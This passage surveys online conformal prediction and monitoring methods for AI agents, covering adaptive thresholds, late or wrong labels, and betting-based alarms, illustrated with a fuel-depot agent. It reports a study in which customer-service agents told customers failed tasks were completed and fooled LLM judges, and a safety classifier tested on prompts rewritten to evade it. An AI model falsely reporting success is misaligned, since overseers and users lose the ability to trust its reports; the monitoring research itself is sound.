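*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) argues that long-run coverage alone is too weak a goal. Its example is a rule that ignores the question, returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. This rule has a miss rate of 10 percent on any sequence and reaches the target faster than ACI does. ACI isn't this bad, but a large step pushes it toward this behavior, as the gauge example showed. Later work answers the objection in three ways, each with its own requirements.

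A method with a good regret bound cannot behave like the useless rule, whose regret under the pinball loss keeps growing. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed threshold is 0.90, with an average loss of 0.045 per case. Switching between thresholds of 1 and 0 in the proportions nine to one gives an average loss of 0.09, so the rule's regret grows by an average of 0.045 per case. But neither low regret nor good coverage implies the other, so an operator needs guarantees of both. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that on arbitrary sequences a method can match the loss of the best fixed threshold without achieving any useful coverage.

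*Coverage within groups and at each threshold.* Bastani and colleagues group together cases in which the method used roughly the same threshold, and require 90 percent coverage in each group. The useless rule fails this test because it covers every case at one threshold and none at the other. They can also require 90 percent coverage at each threshold within groups of inputs, such as gauge questions, even when those groups overlap. This takes many cases. With 20 ranges of thresholds and 5 groups of inputs there are 100 combinations, so 10,000 cases leave an average of only 100 for each, and chance alone moves coverage by about three percentage points. Their algorithm also relies on the full record of past coverage, and it adapted poorly to changing data in simulations by Gibbs and Candès.

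Ramalingam and colleagues offer a lighter alternative that extends ACI to groups. Each group has a number, and the threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for all its groups. Those numbers rise after a miss and fall after a hit. In their experiments, their method reached the target faster than Bastani and colleagues' algorithm. The proven limit on a group's excess misses grows with the square root of the total number of cases, so it is loose for a small group in a long stream.

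All these methods require knowing which groups a case belongs to before producing an answer. An agent that has already called the tool can place a case in the group "needs the gauge", but it usually can't tell in advance whether a case belongs in "the manual is out of date on this point".

The most direct reply is to guarantee small sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies intervals for numbers between 0 and 1 and compares their average length with that of the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight. If the cases are exchangeable, a method can match that length with almost no extra misses. On arbitrary sequences, it can stay within a constant factor of that length only by missing several times more often than the target allows. For instance, if the shortest interval of interest is 0.001 and the method's intervals may be up to five times as long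 as the best fixed one, the number of misses grows by a factor of log(1000)/log(5), or about 4.3, ignoring constants.

An example with a 50 percent target shows why. In the first half of the stream, all values lie between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, they either spread out between 0 and 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. With hindsight it is best to cover only the half with the narrower range, but nobody knows at the start which half that will be. A method that covers the early values may use intervals a hundred times too long, and one that waits may later have to cover values spread over the whole range. Srinivas also proves that no single method is best for both arbitrary and exchangeable sequences. An operator who insists on correct long-run coverage under any drift must therefore accept that the sets can become very large.

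### Tests on language models

Almost all the evidence for these corrections so far comes from stock prices, electricity demand, epidemics and images. Few tests seem to use language models, and some papers have names that suggest such a test but keep the threshold fixed. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) filters claims with a method it also calls ACI, but it sets the threshold once from a calibration set. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) decides when a model should stop reasoning. It updates a small scoring component during each problem without using correct answers, and the stopping threshold does not change.

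*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies the ACI update to language model outputs and derives an identity like the one above. As long as the threshold never reaches the ends of its permitted range, the average risk that the update tracks differs from α only by the threshold's total movement divided by γT. According to the paper, this is an algebraic property of the update and not a guarantee about the risk of the outputs the system emits. None of these studies shows how quickly an agent recovers after a real tool update, or how often it would have to hand over cases in the meantime.

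### An action that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent can also start the pumps. Tank 3 holds 5,000 litres and its limit is 9,000, so it has room for 4,000 more. After the gauge update, the agent reads 1,321 litres, concludes that there is room for 7,679, and pumps in 7,000, which spills fuel onto the ground. ACI records a miss and lowers αₜ by 0.0045. Later answer sets become slightly larger, and the average returns to its target over thousands of cases, but these corrections don't undo the spill.

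The long-run guarantee also allows misses to cluster. Starting from αₜ = 0.10 with γ = 0.005, up to 23 misses in a row are possible before the set contains everything. After 800 cases without a miss, αₜ has risen to 0.50, which raises the limit to 112. If the depot made ten irreversible transfers among 10,000 routine questions, the agent could get all ten wrong and add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

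A larger γ shortens such runs but can't prevent the first miss. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani extend their guarantee to any loss between 0 and 1, so the operator can count a spill as 1 and a wrong phone number as 0.01. The guarantee still limits only the average loss. As we saw earlier, no useful guarantee for the next case is possible without assumptions about the data, so a person would have to approve every transfer. Letting the agent act alone requires an assumption about how the gauge can change or a check of the reading before the pump starts.

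## What if correct answers arrive late, are unreliable or never arrive?

Online correction works only if the operator learns whether each answer set contained the correct answer. For an agent, this information may arrive weeks late, come from an unreliable judge or cover only some of the runs. Researchers have adapted the update to each of these problems, but every adaptation requires the operator to know something about how the feedback fails.

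### How does an operator learn that a run went wrong?

The fuel depot could check an answer about tank 3 by sending someone to measure the tank with a dipstick. Such an audit is accurate but too slow to do for every question. Automated tests, such as a script that checks whether a promised refund is in the database, are faster but cover only the outcomes someone thought to test.

Operators get complaints for free, but users complain only about errors they notice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by customer-service agents in a simulated environment. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent told the customer that it had completed the task. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive.

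Another option is to use a language model as a judge. Advani showed five models the records of such runs and asked whether the agent had done its task. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, and guessing gives 0.5. Confident closing messages tended to mislead the judges. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

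How well a judge detects errors depends heavily on what it reads. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted errors in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs with errors that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the original runs just as often because the text it read was identical. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all of these errors and none of 100 correct runs.

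Judges can also reject runs that succeeded. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), good judges of agents that operate phones were right in about 86 to 95 percent of cases. They made some mistakes because a successful change, such as a deleted database entry, was not visible on the screen.

Even a correct verdict may never reach the operator. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the automated judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect.

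### Late labels

The simplest way to handle delay is to apply each correction when its label arrives:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η × (sum of errᵢ − α over the cases i whose labels arrive at time t),

where qₜ is the threshold and η is the step size. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that the average error rate after T cases is then within 1/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T of α. This assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that every label arrives, correctly, within d cases. With η = 0.05, d = 100 and T = 10,000, the bound is 1.2 percentage points.

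A delay can still disrupt the agent's answers for a long time. Suppose the depot learns the result of each gauge question 30 questions later and uses ACI with γ = 0.005. With immediate feedback, the agent missed 17 questions in a row after the switch to gallons. Now it misses 47, because the first 30 labels to arrive after the switch still concern the old gauge. When it recovers, 30 more reports of misses have yet to arrive, and each lowers the working rate αₜ further. The rate falls to about −0.11, and the agent returns every possible answer for nearly 250 questions.

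If auditors can keep only K cases open at once, Wang and Simeone's method randomizes whether to follow each new case and for how long. When a label arrives, the update divides its correction by the probability of following the case for that long, so that labeled cases also represent unlabeled ones. Prediction sets that are empty or contain every possible answer need no follow-up, because it is already known whether they contain the correct answer.

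The guarantee now covers only the error rate averaged over these random choices. The second term of the bound becomes about 6.4 × (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), which is 16 percentage points in the example with K = 4. A bound this wide is hardly useful, but the method did much better than this in tests.

One test used a system that retrieves passages and extracts answers to questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The correct answers, or labels, arrived after simulated delays averaging 30 questions. The target was an average loss of 0.3, where a loss of 1 means that no answer in the set overlaps with the correct one. A simple scheme that tracked only the newest questions received almost no labels when it could keep up to four questions open, and its loss stayed near 1. It needed room for 16 to reach the target. The randomized scheme approached the target faster as its capacity grew, and with room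 for 32 open questions its answer sets were almost as small as with unlimited capacity. The other tests used tumour images, photographs and wireless signals, and none involved an agent.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a judge passes 20 percent of errors and never flags a correct output. The update holds the rate of *reported* errors at the 10 percent target, so the true error rate is 0.10/0.80 = 12.5 percent. In 10,000 runs there are 1,250 errors, of which the judge flags 1,000 and passes 250. The operator sees only the flagged errors, so the system appears to be exactly on target.

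More generally, if a judge flags a share s of wrong outputs and a share f of correct ones,

true error rate = (reported error rate − f) / (s − f).

Zhang and colleagues use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the error counts of judges. An operator can apply it in the online update by replacing each reported errₜ with (errₜ − f)/(s − f). In the example, each flagged error then counts as 1.25 errors, which brings the true rate back to 10 percent.

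Mohammadi recommends reporting the denominator, s − f, for judges. If it is zero, as it was for the judge that saw only the replies, no formula can recover the true error rate from the verdicts. The same is true of a quality gate that never flags anything. Planting errors in correct runs gives estimates of s and f, but only for the kinds of errors planted.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyze what happens without a correction. If a misses are reported as hits and b hits as misses, the true miss rate differs from α by at most

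(1 + η)/(ηT) + |a − b|/T + max(αa, (1 − α)b)/T.

In the example, a is 250 and b is 0, so the second term is 2.5 percentage points, which equals the gap between 10 and 12.5 percent. The third term arises because wrong reports can push the threshold far outside its normal range. A filter removes this term by ignoring impossible reports, such as a reported miss by a set that contains everything.

Removing the second term requires an estimate of how often the reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate this by sometimes deliberately returning a full or empty set, for which the correct report is known, and checking the report they receive. If errors in the reports are independent and occur at a fixed rate below 50 percent, the gap shrinks to zero as the numbers of cases and of these tests grow.

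Their main test used image classification and gave hits and misses the same chance of being misreported. This has the opposite effect to a lenient judge. With one report in ten wrong and a 10 percent target, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the formula gives a true error rate of zero, because false alarms alone account for all the reported errors. The ordinary update therefore covered far more than 90 percent of cases, and its sets grew towards all 100 classes as misreports became more frequent. The version with probes stayed close to 90 percent. Neither this test nor a second one, on ratings of photographs, involved a language model.

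Drift can affect the judge as well. A judge that reads 1,321 in the gauge's "volume" field will probably accept "1,321 litres", even if it checks every step. Suppose 15 percent of questions need the gauge, the agent gets all of them wrong, and the judge accepts every wrong answer. If the reported error rate stays at 10 percent, the true rate is 12.5 percent from the other questions plus 15 percent from these, or 27.5 percent. Counting each flagged error as 1.25 errors would only lower this to 25 percent. To discover the problem, the depot needs labels that don't depend on the gauge, such as dipstick measurements.

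### Labels for only some cases

An operator who can't check every answer can check a random sample. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, leave the threshold unchanged when no label arrives and otherwise use

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (η/pₜ)(errₜ − α),

where pₜ is the probability of receiving the label. If the depot audits one answer in ten, each label counts ten times. The long-run error rate still approaches α on average over the luck of which labels arrive. (If none happened to arrive, the threshold would never move.)

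With labels for 10 percent of Amazon's daily stock prices, small and medium steps kept coverage near its target, while large steps produced very wide intervals. Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a robot arm that learned to wipe with a sponge by imitating a person. When the person switched from a straight path to a zigzag, the robot became less certain and asked for help more often.

The probability pₜ may depend on the question and on past cases, but it must be known and above zero, and it must not depend on whether the answer is wrong. User ratings usually violate the last condition. Suppose users rate half of all wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. An update that treats the ratings as a random sample holds the error rate among rated answers at 10 percent, but the true rate is then about 2 percent and the sets are larger than necessary. If users instead overlook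 most errors, the true rate can exceed the target.

An agent that may decline to answer gets ratings only for the answers it gives. The method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) controls the error rate among those answers. It gives a weight to each of 1,000 thresholds and picks one at random according to the weights. If the agent gives an answer with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have allowed the same answer, so one rating updates the weights of all of them. The bound on the excess error rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, but it is ten times looser for a system that answers only one question in ten. The bound holds even if someone chooses new questions in response to the agent's past behaviour.

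Lee and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, with a target error rate of 10 percent in most of the tests. When 80 percent of 60,000 questions came from Natural Questions and the rest from the easier TriviaQA, in random order, 13.8 percent of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong. When the proportions were reversed, 7.0 percent were wrong. In a simulated conversation in which models asked, answered and rated questions, the error rate was about 11 percent after 15,000 questions, compared with 19 percent without abstention. These tests come closest to an agent, although the models called no tools.

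GPT-5.4-nano rated the responses in the main tests. It saw the correct answers and agreed with people on 91.7 percent of about 4,300 responses, so its disagreement rate of 8.3 percent was almost as large as the target error rate. If the same disagreement rate applied to the answers given, a reported error rate of 10 percent could mean a true rate below 2 percent if every disagreement were a correct answer marked wrong, or above 18 percent if every one were a wrong answer marked correct.

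Search tools have a related problem, because users can identify the right document only if the search returned it. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) addresses this for independent cases, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the approach to changing streams. ACI can use such feedback without modification, since its updates depend only on whether the search missed the right document.

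### Outcomes for accepted runs only

Errors in the runs a filter accepts do not represent the errors that rejected runs would have produced, a problem called selective labelling. Suppose a filter accepts 800 of 1,000 runs and sends the other 200 to a person. If 40 of the accepted runs are wrong, the operator sees an error rate of 5 percent and considers relaxing the filter. But the filter rejected the other 200 runs because they looked risky. If 80 of them would have failed, the error rate without the filter would be 12 percent.

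To correct for this, the operator has to let some rejected runs go ahead. If a random tenth of them go ahead and 8 of those 20 fail, each of the 8 failures counts ten times, and the estimated error rate is (40 + 80)/1,000, or 12 percent.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ACI, with a separate working rate for each action. If the system chose an action with probability π, the update for that action uses errₜ/π in place of errₜ, and the updates for all other actions use zero. Each action's miss rate then approaches α over all cases, including those in which the system chose something else. The system must record the correct probabilities and everything that influenced its choice, and every action must keep some minimum chance of selection. The method needs more cases when this minimum is lower.

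In one simulation, ordinary ACI met its 90 percent target on the recorded outcomes, but the sets for a rarely chosen action would have covered only about 42 percent of that action's outcomes. In another, weighting reduced the largest coverage gap from about 25 percentage points to under 2. The benefit disappeared when the method was given the wrong probabilities, although a variant that also predicts misses kept the gap at 3 points. On data from an online fashion shop and from stock portfolios, ordinary ACI was already within 3 points of its target, so weighting had little to correct. None of these tests used a language model.

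Random trials are also risky when an action cannot be undone. If the depot let a rejected fuel transfer go ahead to get a label, it might cause the spill that the filter is meant to prevent. It could try the transfer in a simulation instead, but the label would be only as reliable as the simulated gauge.

### No feedback on any answer the system gives

Sometimes the operator never learns whether the system's answers were right, and can only obtain correct labels by handing some questions to an expert instead of answering them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. With probability ε, the system requests the correct label and returns no answer set. It can then check which of its candidate thresholds would have produced a set containing the label.

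Each threshold m lies between 0 and 1. At m = 0 the set contains only the most probable answer, and at m = 1 it contains every answer. A threshold gets a reward of 1 − m(1 − β) if its set would have contained the correct answer and nothing otherwise, so among sets that contain the correct answer, smaller ones get more. The operator chooses β, which sets the balance between coverage and set size. After each query, the method subtracts each threshold's reward from 1 and divides the result by ε, to make up for the questions it did not ask about. For all other questions it picks a threshold at random, strongly favouring those with the highest estimated rewards.

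With M thresholds and ε = T^(−1/3), expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

even when every question that goes to the expert counts as a miss. For 10,000 questions and 32 thresholds, the system queries about 464 questions and guarantees coverage of β − 0.22. A guarantee of 90 percent would take more than 105,000 questions even with β = 1, a setting that gives the method no reason to keep its sets small.

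The expert's labels must be correct, and the questions must not depend on what the system does. An attacker who adapts to the system's answers violates the second condition. Querying an expert with a dipstick at random would reveal that the gauge had switched to gallons, which CoFact's label-free weighting would not.

Skalse and colleagues tested their method on a safety monitor for prompts to language models. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79 percent on ordinary prompts but only 59 percent on prompts rewritten to evade detection. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed minimum on both, and the method requested the correct label for about 5 percent of prompts. On the rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the prediction sets included the correct category 72 percent of the time and contained three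 of the 14 categories on average. ACI, which received every label, achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets.

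## Can an operator detect a lapsed guarantee and issue a new one?

Online correction brought the depot's miss rate back to 10 percent while the agent went on misreading the tanks, so an operator could no longer detect the fault from the miss rate. An operator can instead leave the threshold alone, count the misses and raise an alarm when there are too many. After a repair, the system needs a new certificate. A certificate guarantees a maximum miss rate, called the allowance.

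Detecting a lapse and issuing a new certificate can both go wrong by chance. Even a system that still meets its guarantee has occasional streaks of errors, so an operator who runs an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Each new certificate also has some chance of being wrong, and the more an operator issues, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong.

### Betting against the certificate

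A sequential test can work like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of wealth and, before each question, bets that the system misses more often than its allowance permits. Let b be the allowance, λ the stake, and Mₜ equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The wealth after question t is

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(Mₜ − b)).

Suppose the depot calibrates on 100 cases at α = 0.10 and accepts a 1.25 percent chance that the certificate is wrong. The allowance is 17.5 percent, because only 1.25 percent of calibration sets of this size result in a higher miss rate. With a stake of 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.65 and a covered case by 0.65. If the true miss rate is p, the expected multiplier is 0.65 + 2p, which equals 1 at p = 0.175, so the wealth cannot grow in expectation while the miss rate stays within the allowance.

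Ville's inequality turns this into an alarm. It states that if the bets are never favourable and the wealth starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 40. The expected wealth is still at most 1, but the gambler holds at least 40 in every case where this happens, so it can happen with a probability of at most 1/40, or 2.5 percent. The operator may look after every question and stop at any time, which makes the alarm anytime-valid. (The wealth stays non-negative if the stake is at most 1/b, here about 5.7.)

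At a true miss rate of 40 percent, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by 0.4 × ln 2.65 + 0.6 × ln 0.65, or about 0.13 per question. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 40, which has a logarithm of 3.69, so it takes roughly 28 questions.

The stake affects how fast the alarm goes off but not whether it is valid. With a stake of 2, the wealth typically shrinks unless the miss rate is above about 31 percent, because the many small losses outweigh the occasional gains. After the gauge update, the depot's overall miss rate was 23.5 percent. The best stake for that rate is about 0.42, and the wealth then takes about 320 questions to reach 40. By that point the agent has answered about 48 gauge questions wrong. A monitor for gauge questions alone would be much faster, because every one of them is a miss. With a stake of 2, its wealth passes 40 after four misses. If two monitors have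 to share the 2.5 percent, the threshold rises to 80, which takes five misses. But the gauge questions would need their own certificate, and someone would have had to single them out before the update.

Nobody knows the new miss rate in advance, so the gambler can set each stake from the misses so far. The bet stays valid if each stake is fixed before its question arrives.

### Has something changed, or are there more misses?

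The same kind of bet can test exchangeability itself. *Exchangeability Tests*, a page in the documentation for MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, describes versions for fixed and growing records. For a fixed record, a permutation test computes a statistic that depends on the order of the cases, such as the difference between the average scores in the first and second halves. It then shuffles the cases many times and checks whether the real order gives an unusually large value.

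For a stream, the test computes a conformal p-value for each new case. This is the share of all scores so far, including the newest, that are at least as large as the newest. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely, so the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If scores drift upwards, small p-values become too common, and someone who bets on small p-values tends to make money. The bettor's running wealth is called a conformal test martingale, and Ville's inequality limits its false alarms too.

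No single test is good at detecting every departure from exchangeability, so MAPIE recommends combining several. For example, comparing two halves of a record reveals a trend but may miss a disturbance in the middle.

An exchangeability test can detect a change that doesn't affect coverage. When the new edition of the depot's manual raised some low scores without moving any across the threshold, exchangeability failed but coverage stayed at 90 percent. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Prasanjit Dubey and Xiaoming Huo changed the scores in three ways without changing any of the misses. A conformal test martingale raised an alarm in 14, 96 and 97 percent of the streams, while a betting test of the miss rate did so in 0.3 percent.

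A test can also fail to detect a lapsed guarantee. An exchangeability test that starts after the gauge update detects no change because the scores are stable again, even though the agent misses every gauge question. A test that uses only questions and retrieved text to save the cost of labels would also miss the lowered fill limit.

To test the miss rate, an operator needs correct answers for some questions, but not all. MAPIE's risk monitor gives an alert when the lower confidence bound on the error rate in new labelled cases exceeds the upper bound from reference data by more than a tolerance. An operator could update the monitor with a labelled sample each month.

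Older change detectors can be faster if they are told in advance what shift to look for. One example is CUSUM, which adds up evidence of a shift and restarts from zero whenever the total turns negative. Dubey and Huo simulated a rise in the miss rate from the allowed 10 percent to 12.3 percent. Within 5,000 questions, their betting test detected the rise in 60 percent of streams and the conformal test martingale in 34 percent, while CUSUM and a similar detector, both given the new rate, detected it in 92 to 94 percent. But the thresholds of those two detectors had been tuned to allow at most 5 percent false alarms over 5,000 questions. Over 20,000 questions, they gave false alarms in 19 to 27 percent of streams, compared with 3.6 percent for the betting test.

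### Anytime-FC-RAG, step by step

A single betting test covers one certified configuration. Anytime-FC-RAG, the procedure that Dubey and Huo propose, covers a system that the operator keeps changing. FC-RAG stands for federated conformal retrieval-augmented generation. Several sites each search their own private documents and score the same list of candidate answers with a shared model. A central hub combines the scores and returns an answer set. The guarantee doesn't depend on this arrangement, so the depot could use the same steps with a single collection:

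1. Choose the next configuration, meaning the model, documents, search software and scoring rule. Anything observed so far may influence the choice.
2. Only then draw fresh labelled questions, and use them to set the threshold and the allowance. Charge the certificate's error probability to a calibration budget for the whole deployment, even if the configuration never goes into service.
3. Before each question, fix the configuration, threshold, allowance and stake.
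4. When the correct answer arrives, update the wealth. Carry it over from one configuration to the next, and raise the alarm when it reaches 1/δₑ, where δₑ is a separate budget for false alarms.

Doing step 1 before step 2 keeps the calibration cases from influencing the choice. The timing in step 3 is just as important. In a simulation where the allowance depended on the outcome it was supposed to predict, false alarms occurred in 15 percent of streams, against a budget of 5 percent.

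The calibration budget limits the probability that any of an operator's certificates is wrong. If an operator issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994. Dividing the 5 percent equally among them lowers this to 0.049. An operator who doesn't know how many updates will come can give the r-th certificate a share of 6/(π²r²). The first then gets 61 percent of the budget and the second 15 percent, and the total never exceeds the budget however many follow. Because later shares are smaller, later certificates have wider allowances unless their calibration sets grow. With 1,000 labelled cases each, the allowance rose from 12.1 to 15.0 percent over 100 certificates.

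The main theorem bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm by the sum of the two budgets, regardless of how many updates are made, when, or why. If each budget is 2.5 percent, the bound is 5 percent. An alarm counts as false if no configuration has drifted above its allowance.

The proof uses a hypothetical wealth that equals the real wealth until the system uses a wrong certificate, then drops to zero permanently. No bet on it has a positive expected gain, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 40 with a probability of at most 2.5 percent. The two wealths differ only if some certificate is wrong, which also has a probability of at most 2.5 percent, so the real wealth reaches 40 with a probability of at most 5 percent.

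The proof can't simply assume that every certificate is correct, apply Ville's inequality and then add the probability that the assumption fails, because the operator's decisions can depend on the misses. Suppose the operator keeps the first configuration if the first question is a miss and otherwise installs a second one, whose certificate is wrong with a probability of 2.5 percent. Deployments that start with a miss then have fewer chances to get a wrong certificate, so they are overrepresented among deployments with only correct ones. If the allowance and the true miss rate are both 17.5 percent, the first question is a miss in 17.9 percent of that group, which makes the bet slightly favourable.

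### Why the wealth carries over

An operator can restart the wealth at 1 for each new configuration, but a valid scheme then has to divide the 2.5 percent false-alarm probability among the restarts, which raises the wealth each one needs for an alarm. Otherwise, every restart could raise a false alarm with a probability of 2.5 percent, and the risks would add up as they do for certificates.

Restarting also throws away evidence. If the miss rate is 4 percentage points above the allowed 17.5 percent, even the best stake multiplies the wealth by only about 1.7 over 100 questions. In a simulation with an update every 100 questions and the same 4-point excess, two valid restart schemes detected the problem in 0.6 and 4.5 percent of streams, while a test that carried its wealth over detected it in 99.9 percent.

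The drawback of carrying the wealth over is that it can become extremely small while the miss rate is low. With a stake of 2 and a true miss rate of 10 percent, it typically shrinks to less than a trillionth after 100 questions. If the miss rate then jumps to 40 percent, the wealth takes about 250 questions to reach 40, compared with about 28 if it started from one unit. Dubey and Huo therefore divide the initial unit among many gamblers, who start betting at different times. One of them always starts soon after the change and has lost nothing, but owns only a small share of the unit. They prove an upper limit on the average delay for this version. The table gives the delay in questions for an allowance of 17.5 percent and an alarm at 40. The second column is the approximate delay for a gambler who knows the new miss rate and starts betting at the change.

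| New miss rate | Gambler who knows the rate | Limit, change after 500 questions | Limit, change after 10,000 | Limit, change after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 2,741 | 6,256 | 9,948 | 16,743 |
| 21.5% | 703 | 1,810 | 2,758 | 4,502 |
| 25.5% | 184 | 667 | 916 | 1,373 |

A long quiet period delays the alarm only a little. The size of the excess matters far more, and a depot that answers 50 questions a day could wait months for an alarm if the excess is 2 points.

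### Replayed shifts and a model downgrade

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The model scored the questions once, and the experiment replayed those scores in many orders, called paths. After 500 questions, each path either switched to a single subject or continued unchanged. A separate audit had classified the switches by whether they pushed the miss rate above the allowance. All 210 paths with a harmful switch triggered an alarm within 5,000 questions. None of the 222 paths with a harmless switch or no switch triggered one, nor did 18 paths that the audit could not classify.

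The test is less sharp than the clean separation suggests. The paths reuse the same scores and questions, so the 210 successes are not independent. The paths also include few changes close to the allowance. When Dubey and Huo drew new questions and calibration sets for each trial, the chance of an alarm rose gradually with the excess over the allowance.

Another experiment replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. With a target of 10 percent and 100 fresh calibration cases, the smaller model's miss rate averaged 9.9 percent, matching the theoretical prediction of 10/101. When the threshold came from the larger model's scores instead, the miss rate averaged 16.4 percent. The monitor tests whether the miss rate exceeds an allowance, which was 17.5 percent in this experiment, so an operator who skipped the fresh calibration could not count on the alarm to reveal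 that misses were about two-thirds more frequent than intended. A larger calibration set would narrow the gap between the target and the allowance.

Unannounced changes were harder to detect. On QASC, a set of science questions, a site sometimes changed without a new certificate. The monitor detected 57 percent of the harmful changes and raised an alarm on 0.04 percent of the harmless ones. Comparing a digital fingerprint of each site's components with the certified one worked better, reducing the share of questions that the system answered above its allowance after the change from 29.8 to 0.4 percent. At the depot, a fingerprint would reveal an edited manual or a replaced model, but not a change of unit in an outside gauge whose name and description stayed the same.

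### What happens after the alarm?

Suppose the depot's alarm goes off and the operator adds a rule that converts gallons to litres. The repaired agent is a new configuration, so it needs fresh labels. If 15 percent of questions need the gauge, it takes about 670 questions from ordinary traffic to get 100 gauge questions, and someone has to measure a tank to label each one. Until the labels are collected, the agent has no valid certificate for gauge questions, and people may have to answer them.

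Going back to an earlier configuration takes less work. Its old certificate remains valid without recalibration, provided that its scores have the same distribution as when the operator calibrated it. This would help after a bad search upgrade but not with the gauge, because the old agent never received readings in gallons.

The theorem does not show that any particular repair restores coverage. Once the wealth has reached 40, the operator also cannot restart the test without counting the second alarm's false-alarm probability toward the same 2.5 percent. An operator who wants another warning after the repair must reserve part of that 2.5 percent beforehand, for example by raising both alarms at 80 instead of one at 40.

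The procedure also depends on correct labels. The operator can leave some questions unlabelled by deciding in advance to set their stake to zero, and in one test the error budgets held with one question in ten labelled. For a fixed configuration, labels can also arrive late, provided the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. A lenient judge is more dangerous than missing or late labels. If it passes a fifth of all errors, a true miss rate of 20 percent appears as 16 percent, which is within the allowance, so the monitor will probably not raise an alarm.

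Finally, the guarantee requires a finite list of candidate answers and covers only the average over questions. An agent that writes free text or chooses its own sequence of tool calls needs a different definition of a miss. (ToolChain-CRC, the subject of a later section, contains an alarm for whole runs.)

### Certificates for other situations

Other recent methods certify different things. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) covers a system that stays the same while its calibration set grows. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives a way to choose which answers to release from a model that is still learning. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each set of conditions with labelled data.

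| Method | What it certifies | What it needs | Response to a harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Adaptive Refresh* | The miss rate of each configuration, with one limit on false alarms for the whole deployment | Fresh labels for each configuration | Alarm |
| Hultberg and colleagues | The risk at every size of a growing calibration set | Independent cases from one distribution, or a known shift | None |
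| Khosravi and Huo | The share of released answers that fail an automatic check | A check that gives the same verdict every time | Fewer releases |
| Saeed and colleagues | The error rate among answered cases, for each known set of conditions | Labels from those conditions | Alarm and a stricter threshold, without a guarantee |

An operator may add labelled cases to the calibration set every week and recompute the threshold each time. Hultberg and colleagues prove that with the usual formulas, some of these thresholds will almost certainly have a risk above the target, and that this keeps happening as the set grows. Their method adds a safety margin that shrinks slowly as cases accumulate, which keeps the risk below the target for all the thresholds at once with a chosen probability. For a 10 percent target and 90 percent confidence, their formula needs at least 53 cases to give a useful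 threshold. With 100 calibration cases it allows one miss, while the ordinary rule allows nine. It allows 66 misses among 1,000 cases and 884 among 10,000.

The method can also handle a shift if the operator knows the exact likelihood ratio for each input-answer pair. After a tool update, nobody knows these ratios, and the effect of wrong values is still an open question. The experiments used simulated data and images, so they provide little evidence about language models.

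**Releasing only some answers.** Khosravi and Huo consider a hospital that retrains its own medical model every week and must ensure that fewer than 5 percent of released answers fail a rule-based check. Their gambler bets that a threshold is *safe*, and keeps a separate wealth for each of 15 candidate thresholds. A threshold's wealth grows when an answer it would release passes the check, and shrinks when one fails. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose wealth is high enough. If no threshold qualifies, it releases nothing.

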